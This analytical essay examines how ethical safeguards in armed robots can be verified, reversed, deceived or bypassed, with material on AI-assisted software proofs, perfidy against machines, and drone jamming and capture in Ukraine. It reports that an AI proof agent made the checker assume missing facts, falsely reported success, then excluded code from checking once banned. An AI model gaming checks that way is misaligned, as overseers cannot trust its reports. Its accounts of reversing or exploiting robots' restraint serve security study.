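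Under these rules, the robot on the road would let the villagers take it if it predicted that every means of escape risked bumping into one of them and that staying put did not. The rules therefore always give restraint priority over protecting the robot. An army that wanted a compromise would have to decide how much minor harm to people it would accept to keep a robot. Engineers could then prove that the software applied the army's decision, but they could not prove that the decision was right.

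### Moral limits simple enough for a small checker

The Little Bird's geofence shows that a small, protected checker can enforce a limit on a large, unverified system. The same arrangement could work for a gun if every command to fire had to pass through a checker that unlocked the gun only for shots within fixed limits. A hijacker who took over the large system could not fire outside those limits.

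Engineers must be able to state such a limit exactly, and the checker must get the facts it needs without relying on the large program. The checker also needs a safe default when those facts are missing, which for a gun is usually to keep it locked.

| Limit | What the checker needs to know | Is it simple enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No firing after a set time | The time | Yes, with a protected clock |
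| No more than a set number of shots | A count | Yes |
| No firing without a signed human order | Whether the signature is valid | Yes, unless someone steals or misuses the credentials |
| No firing outside a zone | The robot's position and where the gun is pointing | Yes, if the position data are genuine |
| No firing near listed hospitals | The same, and an up-to-date map | Partly, since it misses unlisted hospitals |
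| No firing at friendly soldiers | A reliable signal from each soldier | Partly, since signals can fail |
| No attacks on civilians or people who surrender | Who people are and what they are doing | No |
| No disproportionate attacks | Expected harm and military advantage | No |

The simple limits are crude substitutes for moral judgement. A zone limit protects only civilians outside the zone. Requiring a signed order for every shot adds a person's judgement, but it also lets a jammer stop the gun from firing.

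Klincewicz's argument therefore holds for a robot that must judge for itself who is a civilian, because that judgement depends on the large program and a hijacker who controls the program also controls the judgement. The argument fails for simpler limits, because a small checker adds little code and can keep flaws elsewhere in the robot from affecting the gun. The checker also reduces the harm that a hijacked robot can do, which weakens Klincewicz's claim that such harm would outweigh the benefits of lawful robots. He admitted that this claim needed a more rigorous defence.

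### AI systems that find flaws and write proofs

The main obstacle to this approach used to be the amount of work it took. Fisher and colleagues reported that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and 11 more to prove correct, plus nine for research on the proof tools. AI systems have since reduced the work of writing proofs, but they have also made flaws easier to find.

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found large numbers of software vulnerabilities, over 99% of which were still unpatched. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they included flaws in every major operating system and browser, and one had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its attention to security. Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to the model. Outsiders cannot check the undisclosed flaws, but the reports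 support Klincewicz's warning about large programs. An army should assume that a capable enemy will find a way into any large program that nobody has verified.

Results on proof writing were mixed early in 2026. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two general reasoning models failed to prove a typical seL4 theorem after about a minute of reasoning. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of 340 theorems.

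By October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had proved with help from AI agents that xv6, a complete operating system kernel used for teaching, always maintains a detailed set of safety properties. The work took 102 days and exposed 11 bugs in the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification, and Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code because it was harder than writing code and proof together. A separate program checks the proof's roughly 1.6 million lines, so people do not have to read them. The proof does not yet show that one program cannot obtain another's secrets, which seL4's proofs do show, within their limits.

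Philipp, who works for a German security company, estimated from a single comparison that AI agents reduced the human effort of producing verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40. But when an agent could not complete a proof, it cheated by making the checking program assume the missing facts, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from checking instead. A person therefore still has to review the agent's assumptions and whether the specification is right. This review is especially important when the specification is a limit on killing.

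So far, this evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage against robots already in service, because the robots' large programs are mostly unproven and an army may be slow to update machines in the field. Defenders can use the same AI systems to find flaws first, but they have to repair each flaw on every robot. For new robots, the evidence favours designers who require every firing command to pass through a small program that has been proven correct. Better tools for finding flaws do not help an attacker where a proof has correctly ruled those flaws out, and such proofs are becoming easier to produce. However, none of these AI projects has yet protected an armed robot in the field.

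## 2016–2020: Ethical software reversed or deceived

A proof that an ethical module meets its specification covers only the version engineers checked. Alan Winfield, who had helped verify one such module, later worked with Dieter Vanderelst, a colleague at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, to deliberately alter another. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they reported that changing one line of code made a helpful robot work against the person it had been helping.

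"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" takes its scenario from the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and bets that a passer-by cannot find it. In the paper's version, the player has a robot assistant, Walter, that can see the ball with X-ray vision. An ethical Walter points to the correct cup when the player is about to choose the wrong one.

### One changed line

In the laboratory, two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, played a similar game in a 3-by-2.5-metre arena. A red Nao played the human and a blue one the assistant. A robot pressed a button by walking onto one of two marked spots on the floor. One button earned a reward and the other a penalty. The blue robot had the correct answer from the start, but the red robot set off towards one of the buttons without it.

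The blue robot's ethical layer ran about once a second and had three modules. The generation module listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. The prediction module inferred from the red robot's direction which button it was heading for, then simulated where both robots would end up after each action. In the simulation, the red robot went wherever the blue robot pointed, and both stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.

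The evaluation module then gave the human and the robot a separate score for each action:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the incorrect button and where the simulation predicts that player will finish. A player standing on the incorrect button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores more than 0.99. The module combined the two scores into a total for each action, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed the line that did this.

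| Version | Total score | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the incorrect button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | The robot does nothing | The robot points to the correct button, and the human changes course |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | The robot walks to the correct button and blocks the human | The robot walks to the correct button and lets the human lose |
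| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | The robot points to the incorrect button, and the human changes course | The robot does nothing |

The robot carried out the action with the highest total only if the highest and lowest totals differed by more than 0.2. The rest of the code was the same in all three versions. The aggressive robot gained nothing from its behaviour and never tried to press the correct button itself.

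### From a guessing game to a weapon

Vanderelst and Winfield published traces of three replications for each case. One would have been enough to show that such a reversal is possible, and more than three would have added little because the results followed from the programming. The aggressive robot could mislead the red one because the red one's program made it follow the pointing arm, but a person might stop trusting Walter after losing once.

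The experiment is much weaker evidence about the misuse of real robots. The researchers had written the blue robot's software, knew which line to change, and did not have to break in. They showed how little an intruder would have to alter once inside, but not how hard it would be to get in. They also did not try to misuse a robot without an ethical layer, so the experiment cannot show that the layer made misuse any easier.

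A reversed ethical module can do more damage if it can impose actions as well as block them. Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical layer can do both, so reversing it makes it steer the robot towards harm. Arkin's governor mostly blocks. If an enemy reversed its decisions, the governor would permit unlawful attacks and stop lawful ones, but it could not start an attack that the robot's controller had not proposed. The enemy would have something close to an armed robot with no governor.

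The exception is the governor's search for the release position that does the least harm. If an enemy reversed that comparison, the governor would choose the position that endangered the most civilians. A designer can avoid this by letting the ethical module lock the gun but not aim it, although the module can then no longer find a less harmful way to carry out a lawful attack.

### What the module adds for a captor

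Vanderelst and Winfield concluded more broadly from their experiment that an ethical robot has to understand people's weaknesses and preferences to help them, and that the same understanding can be used to hurt them. They therefore expected the development of ethical robots, unless governed by law, to increase the risk of misuse.

The obvious reply is that leaving out the ethical module would not remove a robot's ability to predict what people will do, because any capable robot needs that ability. A driverless car with no ethical rules still has to estimate where a pedestrian will step next, and an armed robot tracking a running man has to estimate where he will be when the bullet arrives.

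In the revised conference version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) accepted that hackers can attack ordinary robots too, but argued that these are far harder to turn into weapons than ethical robots. In their view, an ethical robot is "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack" because its behaviour depends on a small number of rules. They did not test this claim, and it seems doubtful even for cars, since a car without ethical rules may also depend heavily on a few numbers, such as the penalty its planning software gives to a collision. The claim applies even less to military robots, because an armed robot is already a weapon.

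An ethical module could still give a captor things that the rest of the robot does not, such as a model of whom to protect. Arkin's governor needs the locations of hospitals and an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. This information might help someone who wanted to kill civilians, though crowded places are easy to find without it. A module that recognises friendly soldiers would be more valuable to an enemy, because reversing one sign in its code would make it select those soldiers as targets.

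People's trust in the robot is another weakness. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, warned that a corrupted machine able to give convincing ethical explanations might persuade people to accept serious wrongs. Arkin's governor gives the operator a reason when it blocks an attack. If the operator relied on those reasons, a corrupted governor that reported a hospital as an ammunition store would be more dangerous than a robot that gave none.

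Cave and colleagues noted that machines without ethical reasoning are also open to error and corruption, and that adding it might make some of them more resilient. For example, a robot might refuse a hijacker's order to shoot prisoners. They did not conclude that ethical modules make robots less secure overall, but they took seriously the possibility that ethical reasoning is especially easy to corrupt. They suggested that regulators might have to restrict it to low-risk uses if nobody could manage the dangers. Such a restriction would rule it out for armed robots.

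Civilians would be worse off if armies followed that advice by leaving out the ethical module but still deployed the robot. The machine ethicists Anderson and Anderson (2019) pointed out in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* that autonomous machines will operate without ethical constraints unless people insist on building them in. The advice makes better sense as an argument against deploying robots that need ethical reasoning to be safe.

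A middle course is to build robots that are ethical only implicitly. Winfield (2018) explained on his blog that his doubts concerned only explicitly ethical robots, which evaluate the ethics of their own actions. The philosopher James Moor had distinguished these from implicitly ethical machines, which are simply designed to avoid harm. Cave and colleagues gave the example of a cash machine that limits how much money it dispenses. A program that locks a robot's gun outside a fixed zone is ethical in the same implicit sense. An enemy who disabled the program could fire the gun outside the zone, but would not gain software for finding people to hurt.

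Winfield later took a darker view of the same experiment. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, and that the answer was to make their ethics impossible to hack. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he was no longer sure. He had no new data from the two robots, but he had become more worried that someone might hack a whole fleet of driverless cars, and less confident that anyone could prevent it.

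### Locking the rules

The 2018 version identified three ways a robot's ethics might fail. A manufacturer might secretly build in behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen had cheated on diesel emissions tests. A user or support engineer might choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Finally, a hacker might change the rules, which Vanderelst and Winfield considered the most serious danger.

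They recommended that robots have no user-adjustable ethics at all, to guard against bad settings. The manufacturer would hard-code the rules so that neither users nor support engineers could access them. An army could go further and store the rules in a chip that nobody can rewrite. The rules would then work without radio contact. A remote intruder could not alter them but might be able to bypass them, and a captor could remove the chip.

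Neither arrangement suits rules of engagement, which change from mission to mission. Because these rules can be stricter than the law but not looser, designers could fix the legal prohibitions permanently and let each mission's orders add further limits. An intruder who tampered with the orders could then remove the added limits but not the legal prohibitions. The intruder could also help an enemy by adding so many limits that the robot never fired. The method works only for rules that designers can state in advance, so it does not cover judgments about a target's military value.

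Vanderelst and Winfield considered protecting the robot's ethical rules from hackers by encrypting them, or by having the robot connect to a secure server to authenticate them. In Winfield's first account, the server would issue a cryptographic "ethics ticket" that the robot needed to switch on its ethical functions. Failed authentication would disable the whole robot in the 2016 version of the paper, but in the 2018 version it would disable only the ethical functions and the robot would keep operating without them.

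The later version makes some sense for a car. If someone has reversed the ethical module, having none may be safer, and the ordinary driving software is still designed to avoid collisions. For an armed robot it would be disastrous, because an enemy could remove the robot's restraint by jamming its link to the server. Disabling the whole robot avoids that danger but, like an automatic kill switch, lets an enemy stop the robot by jamming it and then capture it. Locking only the gun would be better than either option.

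| Remedy | If contact is lost | If the rules of engagement change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a chip that nobody can rewrite | The rules still apply | Someone must replace the chip in every robot |
| Rules in software that users cannot adjust | The rules still apply | The manufacturer must issue an update, and an intruder may try to forge one |
| Server check that disables the robot on failure | The robot stops, and captors may reach it | The server can approve new rules, but only for robots in contact |
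| Server check that disables the ethics on failure | The robot operates without restraint | The same |
| Server check that locks the gun on failure | The robot can drive away but cannot fire | The same |

A robot whose approval to attack lasts several hours can keep operating through a short loss of contact, but its orders may become outdated. Suppose it loses contact at eleven with permission to attack until six, and the two sides agree to a ceasefire at noon. The robot's rules are authentic, but they still permit it to attack. Designers could reduce this risk by making permission to fire expire quickly while prohibitions never expire, though jamming would then disarm the robot sooner.

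A server also gives an enemy a single place to attack. Someone who stole its keys could approve altered rules for every robot at once, and Vanderelst and Winfield expected determined hackers to try. They concluded that securing ethical robots was beyond engineering and would require regulation. That is reasonable for manufacturers that want to stay in business, but an enemy army that has captured a robot will ignore its owner's regulations. Technical safeguards therefore matter more for weapons than for cars.

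### Restraint as something to exploit

An enemy can also exploit the software without changing it. By taking apart one captured robot, he may learn when all the others will hold their fire, which could be more useful to him than reversing the rules of that one robot.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, examined surrender. The signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and a robot would have to recognise the intention behind them and tell whether it was genuine. If it could not, Sparrow expected enemy soldiers to pretend to surrender whenever the robot had them at its mercy and to start fighting again once it had moved on.

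Some of this would not involve deceit. People have little to lose by surrendering to a robot that cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thought that if no soldiers came to collect them, they would be within their rights to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies might then suspect everyone who surrendered to a robot of planning a trick, which he thought would be disastrous. Keeping soldiers close enough to take prisoners would help, but armies use robots partly to keep soldiers at a distance.

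Attackers can exploit protective emblems, such as the red cross, in a similar way. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, begins with an imagined convoy of unmanned vehicles that poses as a medical evacuation. An automated defence system classifies the convoy as protected and does not fire, as the law requires. This allows the convoy to launch loitering munitions at the defenders minutes later, and people die.

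Fighters who use human shields can rely on a robot to calculate that an attack would kill too many civilians. Because the civilians are real, there may be no deception for the robot to detect.

Restraint is easier to exploit in software than in soldiers because software is consistent. White, Kwik and Velenczei argued that an enemy can map the behaviour of a system that always applies a rule the same way. A trick that has worked on one robot is likely to work on every other robot with the same software. Frightened soldiers are less predictable, so someone who plans to fake an injury in front of them has to consider that one of them may shoot anyway. That unpredictability is not worth copying in robots, because it also gets innocent people killed.

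Robots could be required to ask a human before every attack, since a human would be better at recognising a trick. Sparrow pointed out that this would not work when the communications link is down or events move too fast. Alternatively, robots could be allowed to attack only units that are firing. The enemy would quickly learn to stop firing when a robot came near, and would be entitled to do so. Sparrow noted that a weapon that silenced enemy guns just by being nearby would still be worth having, although it could not do many of the other jobs armies want done.

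### What the law on perfidy covers

Camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful ruses, and so are most countermeasures against weapons that use AI, according to *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024). Perfidy, by contrast, means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, or entitles the enemy himself to protection, while intending to betray that belief. Examples from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) include feigning surrender, injury or civilian status and misusing the red cross emblem. A tank may therefore be painted to look like a bush, but attacking from one painted to look like an ambulance is perfidy.

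Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the customary rule is the same and also applies in civil wars. The United States defines the offence more narrowly. Its manual prohibits perfidy only when it is used to kill or wound, according to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal reference from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

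A Colombian operation in July 2008 shows how unsettled the rule on capture is in practice. Soldiers posing as humanitarian workers freed 15 hostages from the FARC guerrilla group and captured two of its members without firing a shot. One soldier wore a red cross emblem, for which President Álvaro Uribe apologised. Almost all other governments accepted the operation.

The rule against perfidy gives a robot's owner little help. It concerns capturing an adversary, which on an ordinary reading means a person. If the four people on the road were enemy fighters who pretended to be injured villagers in order to seize the robot, they would have captured a machine, so their trick would probably not be perfidy unless someone was killed, injured or taken prisoner through it. Using a false red cross would be unlawful even if nobody was hurt, because a separate rule forbids misuse of the emblem.

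Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine, since the definition refers to confidence and belief. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, found that current understandings of the law make it very difficult, if not impossible, to apply the rule when only an AI system has been fooled. An earlier group of experts faced the same question when writing the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations. Price (2020) illustrated it with an attacker who makes officers' pacemakers malfunction, killing some of them. A majority of the experts thought such an attack was perfidy even if it deceived only a device, but others disagreed.

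By June 2026 Velenczei had joined White and Kwik in arguing that existing law covers deliberate cases. They proposed asking whether the false signal made the system give the protection that the law requires, regardless of whether the system "believed" anything. Otherwise, they warned, there would be a "compliance paradox" in which the more faithfully an army built its robots to respect protective signs, the more an enemy could lawfully exploit them. Armies would then have a reason to build robots that ignored such signs, which would harm the wounded. This seems the better interpretation, because the rule exists to keep protective signs trustworthy, and deceiving a machine can get defenders killed just as deceiving a person can.

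Even on that interpretation, the rule may be hard to enforce. White and colleagues noted that a state could claim its own AI system had discovered the trick without anyone intending it. Sparrow added that if the deceived robot could not transmit what it saw and the enemy then destroyed it, people might never learn of the crime.

The robot's owner remains bound by the law even when the enemy breaks it. Kwik explained that an attacker facing human shields must still refrain from a disproportionate attack, so an army may not program its robots to disregard civilians whom the enemy has put in danger. But under the Oslo Manual, another non-binding expert study, a person who takes over a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the degree and for as long as he controls it. While two sides struggle for control, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

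### Human soldiers and the same tricks

Perfidy was prohibited before robots existed, because soldiers kept falling for false surrenders. The FARC guards had the full human ability to read faces and intentions, yet they still helped their hostages onto the helicopter. Vulnerability to deception is therefore not a defect specific to ethical software, and a robot that accepted a false surrender would often have done no worse than a decent soldier.

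Soldiers have some advantages over robots. They can notice that a wounded man is watching them too carefully, and after one false surrender they will treat the next with more suspicion. The law permits an attack when it is reasonable to conclude that a surrender is false. Sparrow thought a robot might recognise perfidy if people who had surrendered immediately opened fire, but would find it much harder to judge their intentions the next time. But soldiers can become too suspicious. Those who have lost friends to a trick may stop taking prisoners, which a robot would not do out of anger.

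How suspicious a robot should be depends partly on the standard it has to meet. Sparrow described three possible standards for recognising surrender: how well soldiers actually do, how well they do when they make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Unless a robot gets better at telling real surrenders from fake ones, it can only shoot fewer people who have surrendered by sparing more who are pretending. If one surrendering soldier in twenty is pretending, a robot that ignored every surrender would kill nineteen people who had really surrendered for each one who was pretending.

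A robot on its own can risk being fooled more often than a soldier can, because it does not have to survive. It can also protect itself without lowering its threshold for using lethal force, since the law does not require it to wait until a man who has surrendered is close enough to seize it. The robot on the road could refuse to shoot a man who lay down as if injured, and still back away from his three companions and call for a medic. Similarly, an army can stop and search a suspicious ambulance without attacking it.

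## 2022–2026: Jamming, capture and reuse in the war in Ukraine

Unlike faking a surrender, jamming a robot doesn't require knowing how it will respond, because the enemy only has to break the radio link between the robot and its operator. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, jamming became routine on both sides, and engineers responded by enabling drones to carry out more of an attack without a pilot.

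Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* his six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small four-propeller aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles, and most explode on impact. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31% of the team's sorties. Ukraine's own jammers brought it down on about 3% more because nobody had warned the team, and interference from other drones ruined at least another 3%.

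If a child steps out from behind the target, only the pilot can turn such a drone away, and only while the link works. Even without jamming, hills and buildings often block the signal when the drone flies close to the ground. Jajcay's team sometimes pointed the drone at the target and relied on momentum for the last stretch, when nobody could turn it away.

### Radio, cable and onboard tracking

Encryption keeps an enemy from watching a drone's video or forging its commands, but the enemy can still drown out the signal. A radio that keeps changing frequency is harder to jam because the jammer has to follow it or cover many frequencies at once. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes how Russian jammers in Ukraine cut the links and shortened the range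 of the Skydio X2, a drone that used fixed frequencies. Skydio, an American company, had designed the X2 for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little jamming.

Such improvements may not last. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device became obsolete within three months. The team then developed camera-based navigation, which lets a drone continue its mission when an enemy jams both its radio and satellite signals.

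A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin cable that it unwinds as it flies, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*. Because it does not use radio, jamming has no effect on it, and the pilot has a clear picture right up to the target. Russian forces were the first to use such drones at scale, in the Kursk region in August 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025). The engineers behind them had also considered AI targeting, but it was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware. Designers can therefore respond to jamming by abandoning radio, without giving the machine more autonomy.

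The cable has drawbacks. The spool makes the drone heavier, slower and easier to shoot down. The cable can snag or break, it prevents the drone from circling a target, and its glint in the sun can lead an enemy to the pilot. In 2025, Jajcay put the price of a drone with 10 kilometres of cable at about twice that of a radio-controlled one. Range has become less of a limit. Most of one Ukrainian team's spools held 10 kilometres of cable in spring 2025, while the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has reported strikes at over 30 kilometres. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres.

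With onboard tracking, the drone's computer flies the last part of the attack. CSIS describes one of the most widely used systems, VGI-9, in which the pilot locks onto a target in the video and the computer then steers towards it, even if the target moves or the link fails. VGI-9 also has a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed a jammed area. This mode is better for restraint than a target lock, since the drone attacks nothing while it is out of contact and the pilot takes over afterwards. But if the link never returns, an armed drone flies on until it hits something or its battery runs out.

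| Design | Resistance to jamming | Can the operator call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted radio | None from encryption itself | Yes, until the link fails |
| Frequency-changing radio | Some, until the enemy's jammers catch up | Yes, until the link fails |
| Fibre-optic cable | Complete against radio jamming | Yes, until just before impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Onboard tracking | High once the drone has locked on | Only while a link lasts |

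Onboard tracking is most useful when the link has failed, but then nobody can call off the attack. CSIS reports that the distance at which drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 18 seconds, 1 kilometre in a minute and 2 kilometres in two minutes. In less than a minute, a soldier can surrender or a bus can pull up beside the target.

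The danger is smaller if the pilot locks on late. Russia's portable jammers typically protect only the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object, so a pilot who keeps control of the drone up to the edge of that area gives up control for less than 20 seconds. Long-range jamming forces the pilot to lock on earlier. The American rule on lost communications would permit the attack in both cases, because an operator chose the target before the link failed.

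Fibre therefore comes closest to meeting both design aims, where terrain and cable length allow it. An enemy cannot jam the drone or send it forged radio commands, and a person can still stop the attack.

A pilot who can stop an attack may not want to. ISW, an American institute that tracks the war, observes that live video should in theory help pilots tell civilians from soldiers. Yet Russian FPV drones hit obvious civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry concluded that it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. In RUSI's *In northern Ukraine, it was boy vs. Russian drone. The boy won*, the military researcher Robert Tollast discussed fibre-optic drones in connection with these attacks. A better link helps a pilot carry out his decisions, whether lawful or criminal, and makes it harder for him to claim afterwards that he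 could not see whom he was attacking.

A live link also allows people to surrender to a drone, which cannot accept a surrender once it has locked on to someone and lost the link. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*, a lot of footage shows Russian soldiers surrendering to flying drones, and Ukraine set up a programme that uses drones to help them do it. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* relays a manufacturer's claim that three soldiers surrendered to its armed ground robot. The headline calls it an AI robot, but an operator was controlling it remotely.

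CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* found no fully autonomous system in the field, meaning one that could take a goal and handle everything from navigation to the strike, although Russia's V2U drone came closest. Ground robots have less autonomy than aircraft. Their crews still need backup radios and airborne relays, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, and autonomous navigation for them is still in development. A Ukrainian fibre-optic spool unveiled in 2025 fits ground robots as well as drones, so ground robots can also resist jamming without choosing their own targets.

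### Reported hit rates

The case for onboard tracking rests largely on untested figures. Several CSIS interviewees, from different military organisations and companies, agreed that it raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, gave 30–50% without AI and around 80% with it. Jajcay's team, which flew ordinary radio-controlled drones, hit the intended target in 43% of sorties.

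A Russian counter-drone unit claimed a much lower success rate for Ukraine's FPV drones. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* reports the unit's claim, made through the newspaper Izvestia, that 90% of them did not reach their targets around Bakhmut. The unit has an obvious incentive to claim a high failure rate because its job is to stop drones.

| Who gave the figure | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance | Basis |
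|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | 43% | Not given | One team's own count |
| CSIS | About 10–20% | About 70–80% | Interviewees' estimates |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% | Commentary on the war |
| Russian unit, via Izvestia | 10% reach the target | Not given | A combatant's claim about its enemy |

CSIS summarises its figures as a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. A rise from Jajcay's 43% to 80% would not double the rate. Success rates also depend on which missions and hits are counted. When Jajcay included missions that his team turned down because of weather, faults or interference, its success rate fell to between 20% and 30%. He counted a hit only if the warhead exploded on the right target, whereas CSIS describes guided drones as striking within a "reasonable radius". The targets also differed, since most of his team's had already been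 struck by another weapon.

A fair test would have the same crews attack the same kinds of target under the same jamming, with and without the guidance. No such test appears to be public. Based on the figures, the guidance probably helps a good deal against jamming, but they are not enough to measure how much.

They also do not measure restraint. A drone that hits a farmer's van could count as a success if its pilot mistook the van for a military one. Published video is not a reliable measure of restraint either. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the Drone Line* (2025) points out that FPV drones are very good at producing footage of strikes, which both sides can use as propaganda. Neither side has much reason to publish video of a jammed flight or an attack that killed the wrong person. United Nations monitors count only the civilian casualties they can verify, and have said the true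 totals are probably higher.

### Captured drones and ground robots

Jamming often brings a drone down without destroying it. Defence Blog's *Russia’s new kamikaze drone fell into hands of Ukrainian soldiers* reports that after a large Russian attack, Ukrainian soldiers found an almost intact Shahed-136, a long-range drone that explodes on impact. Electronic interference had apparently brought it down. EurAsian Times' *In Rarest Of Rare Military Actions, Ukrainian Ground Robot ‘Tows Away’* reports that a Ukrainian ground robot towed away a nearly undamaged Orlan-30, a Russian reconnaissance drone.

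Russian forces have captured Ukrainian drones too. Ankel, in *Russian soldiers captured a Ukrainian exploding drone*, relayed a Ukrainian military intelligence source's claim that Russian soldiers had taken over a long-range drone and landed it in Kursk. The source said it blew up while they were photographing it and killed some of them. The source is on one side of the war, and the explosion could have come from a deliberately planted device or from the drone's own warhead.

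Reuse is harder to document than capture. The Shahed and Orlan cases show that Ukraine obtained Russian machines, but not that it flew them again. The evidence that Russia reuses Ukrainian drones is indirect. Ukraine reportedly loads software onto some drones to prevent this, which suggests that its engineers expect it. Copying may matter more than reuse. CSIS reports that each side can replicate the other's hardware in weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer. Neither army publishes how many of its machines the enemy has captured, so outsiders cannot calculate a capture rate.

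Public figures on ground robots cover missions and losses inflicted on the enemy. Ukraine's industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. The Defence Ministry claimed 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026, 16,663 in June and a record 31,398 in October. Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) lists the figures for all ten months, which total 171,253.

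The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that units log each successful mission to earn points, which they can spend on equipment. This encourages them to report every success but gives them no reason to report a robot that got stuck and disappeared, so October's 31,398 successful missions could have taken 32,000 attempts or 60,000. Earlier in the year, President Zelenskyy said robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times, once for each mission they had completed by then. That overstates the benefit, because many soldiers would have survived the same trips, although the robots did spare them real risk.

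The ministry also claimed that Ukrainian drones had destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots in 2026. LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026), published on 23 November, gives monthly figures of more than 500 for August, 498 for September and 466 for October. The ministry said it had video of every hit, which makes this claim stronger than most, but outsiders have not checked the videos. The total does not separate destroyed robots from disabled ones, which may later be collected by whoever holds the ground.

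Armies are willing to lose ground robots. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that when an enemy destroys one, its operator survives. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. When Arkin argued that a robot need not survive, he had in mind losing machines instead of soldiers. But soldiers do not always treat a robot as expendable. In October 2026 a Ukrainian battalion reported that one of its men had driven into the danger zone to bring back a damaged robot with a larger vehicle. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV*, jammers and interceptor drones covered him and he returned safely. The unit might have been less tempted to risk his life if the robot had been better locked against enemy use.

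### Measures against reuse

Encryption makes a robot's programs and data unreadable to anyone without the key. An access code is a simpler protection. VGI-9 requires one before each mission, so a captor without the code cannot use the targeting function, though he may still be able to remove the system and fly the drone manually. Neither measure requires the machine to detect its own capture, so both are more dependable than measures that must act at the right moment.

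Data erasure removes the information an enemy most wants, such as keys, maps, video and the crew's launch site. It has to start before the battery fails or the captor cuts the power. Erasure can also destroy evidence. If a robot has just killed civilians, its records may show who gave the order. Designers can reduce this problem by erasing the keys and keeping an encrypted log that only the owner's investigators can open, but an army that wants to hide a crime could still destroy the records itself.

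Ukraine has reportedly gone further by loading drones with malware that acts against their captors. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* lists reported effects that include blocking attempts to reprogram the drone and letting Ukrainians retake control of it. The evidence is thin, since i-HLS, an Israeli security news site, traced the story to a Reddit video purportedly filmed by Russian soldiers. Even if the video is genuine, it doesn't show how many drones carry the software or how often it works.

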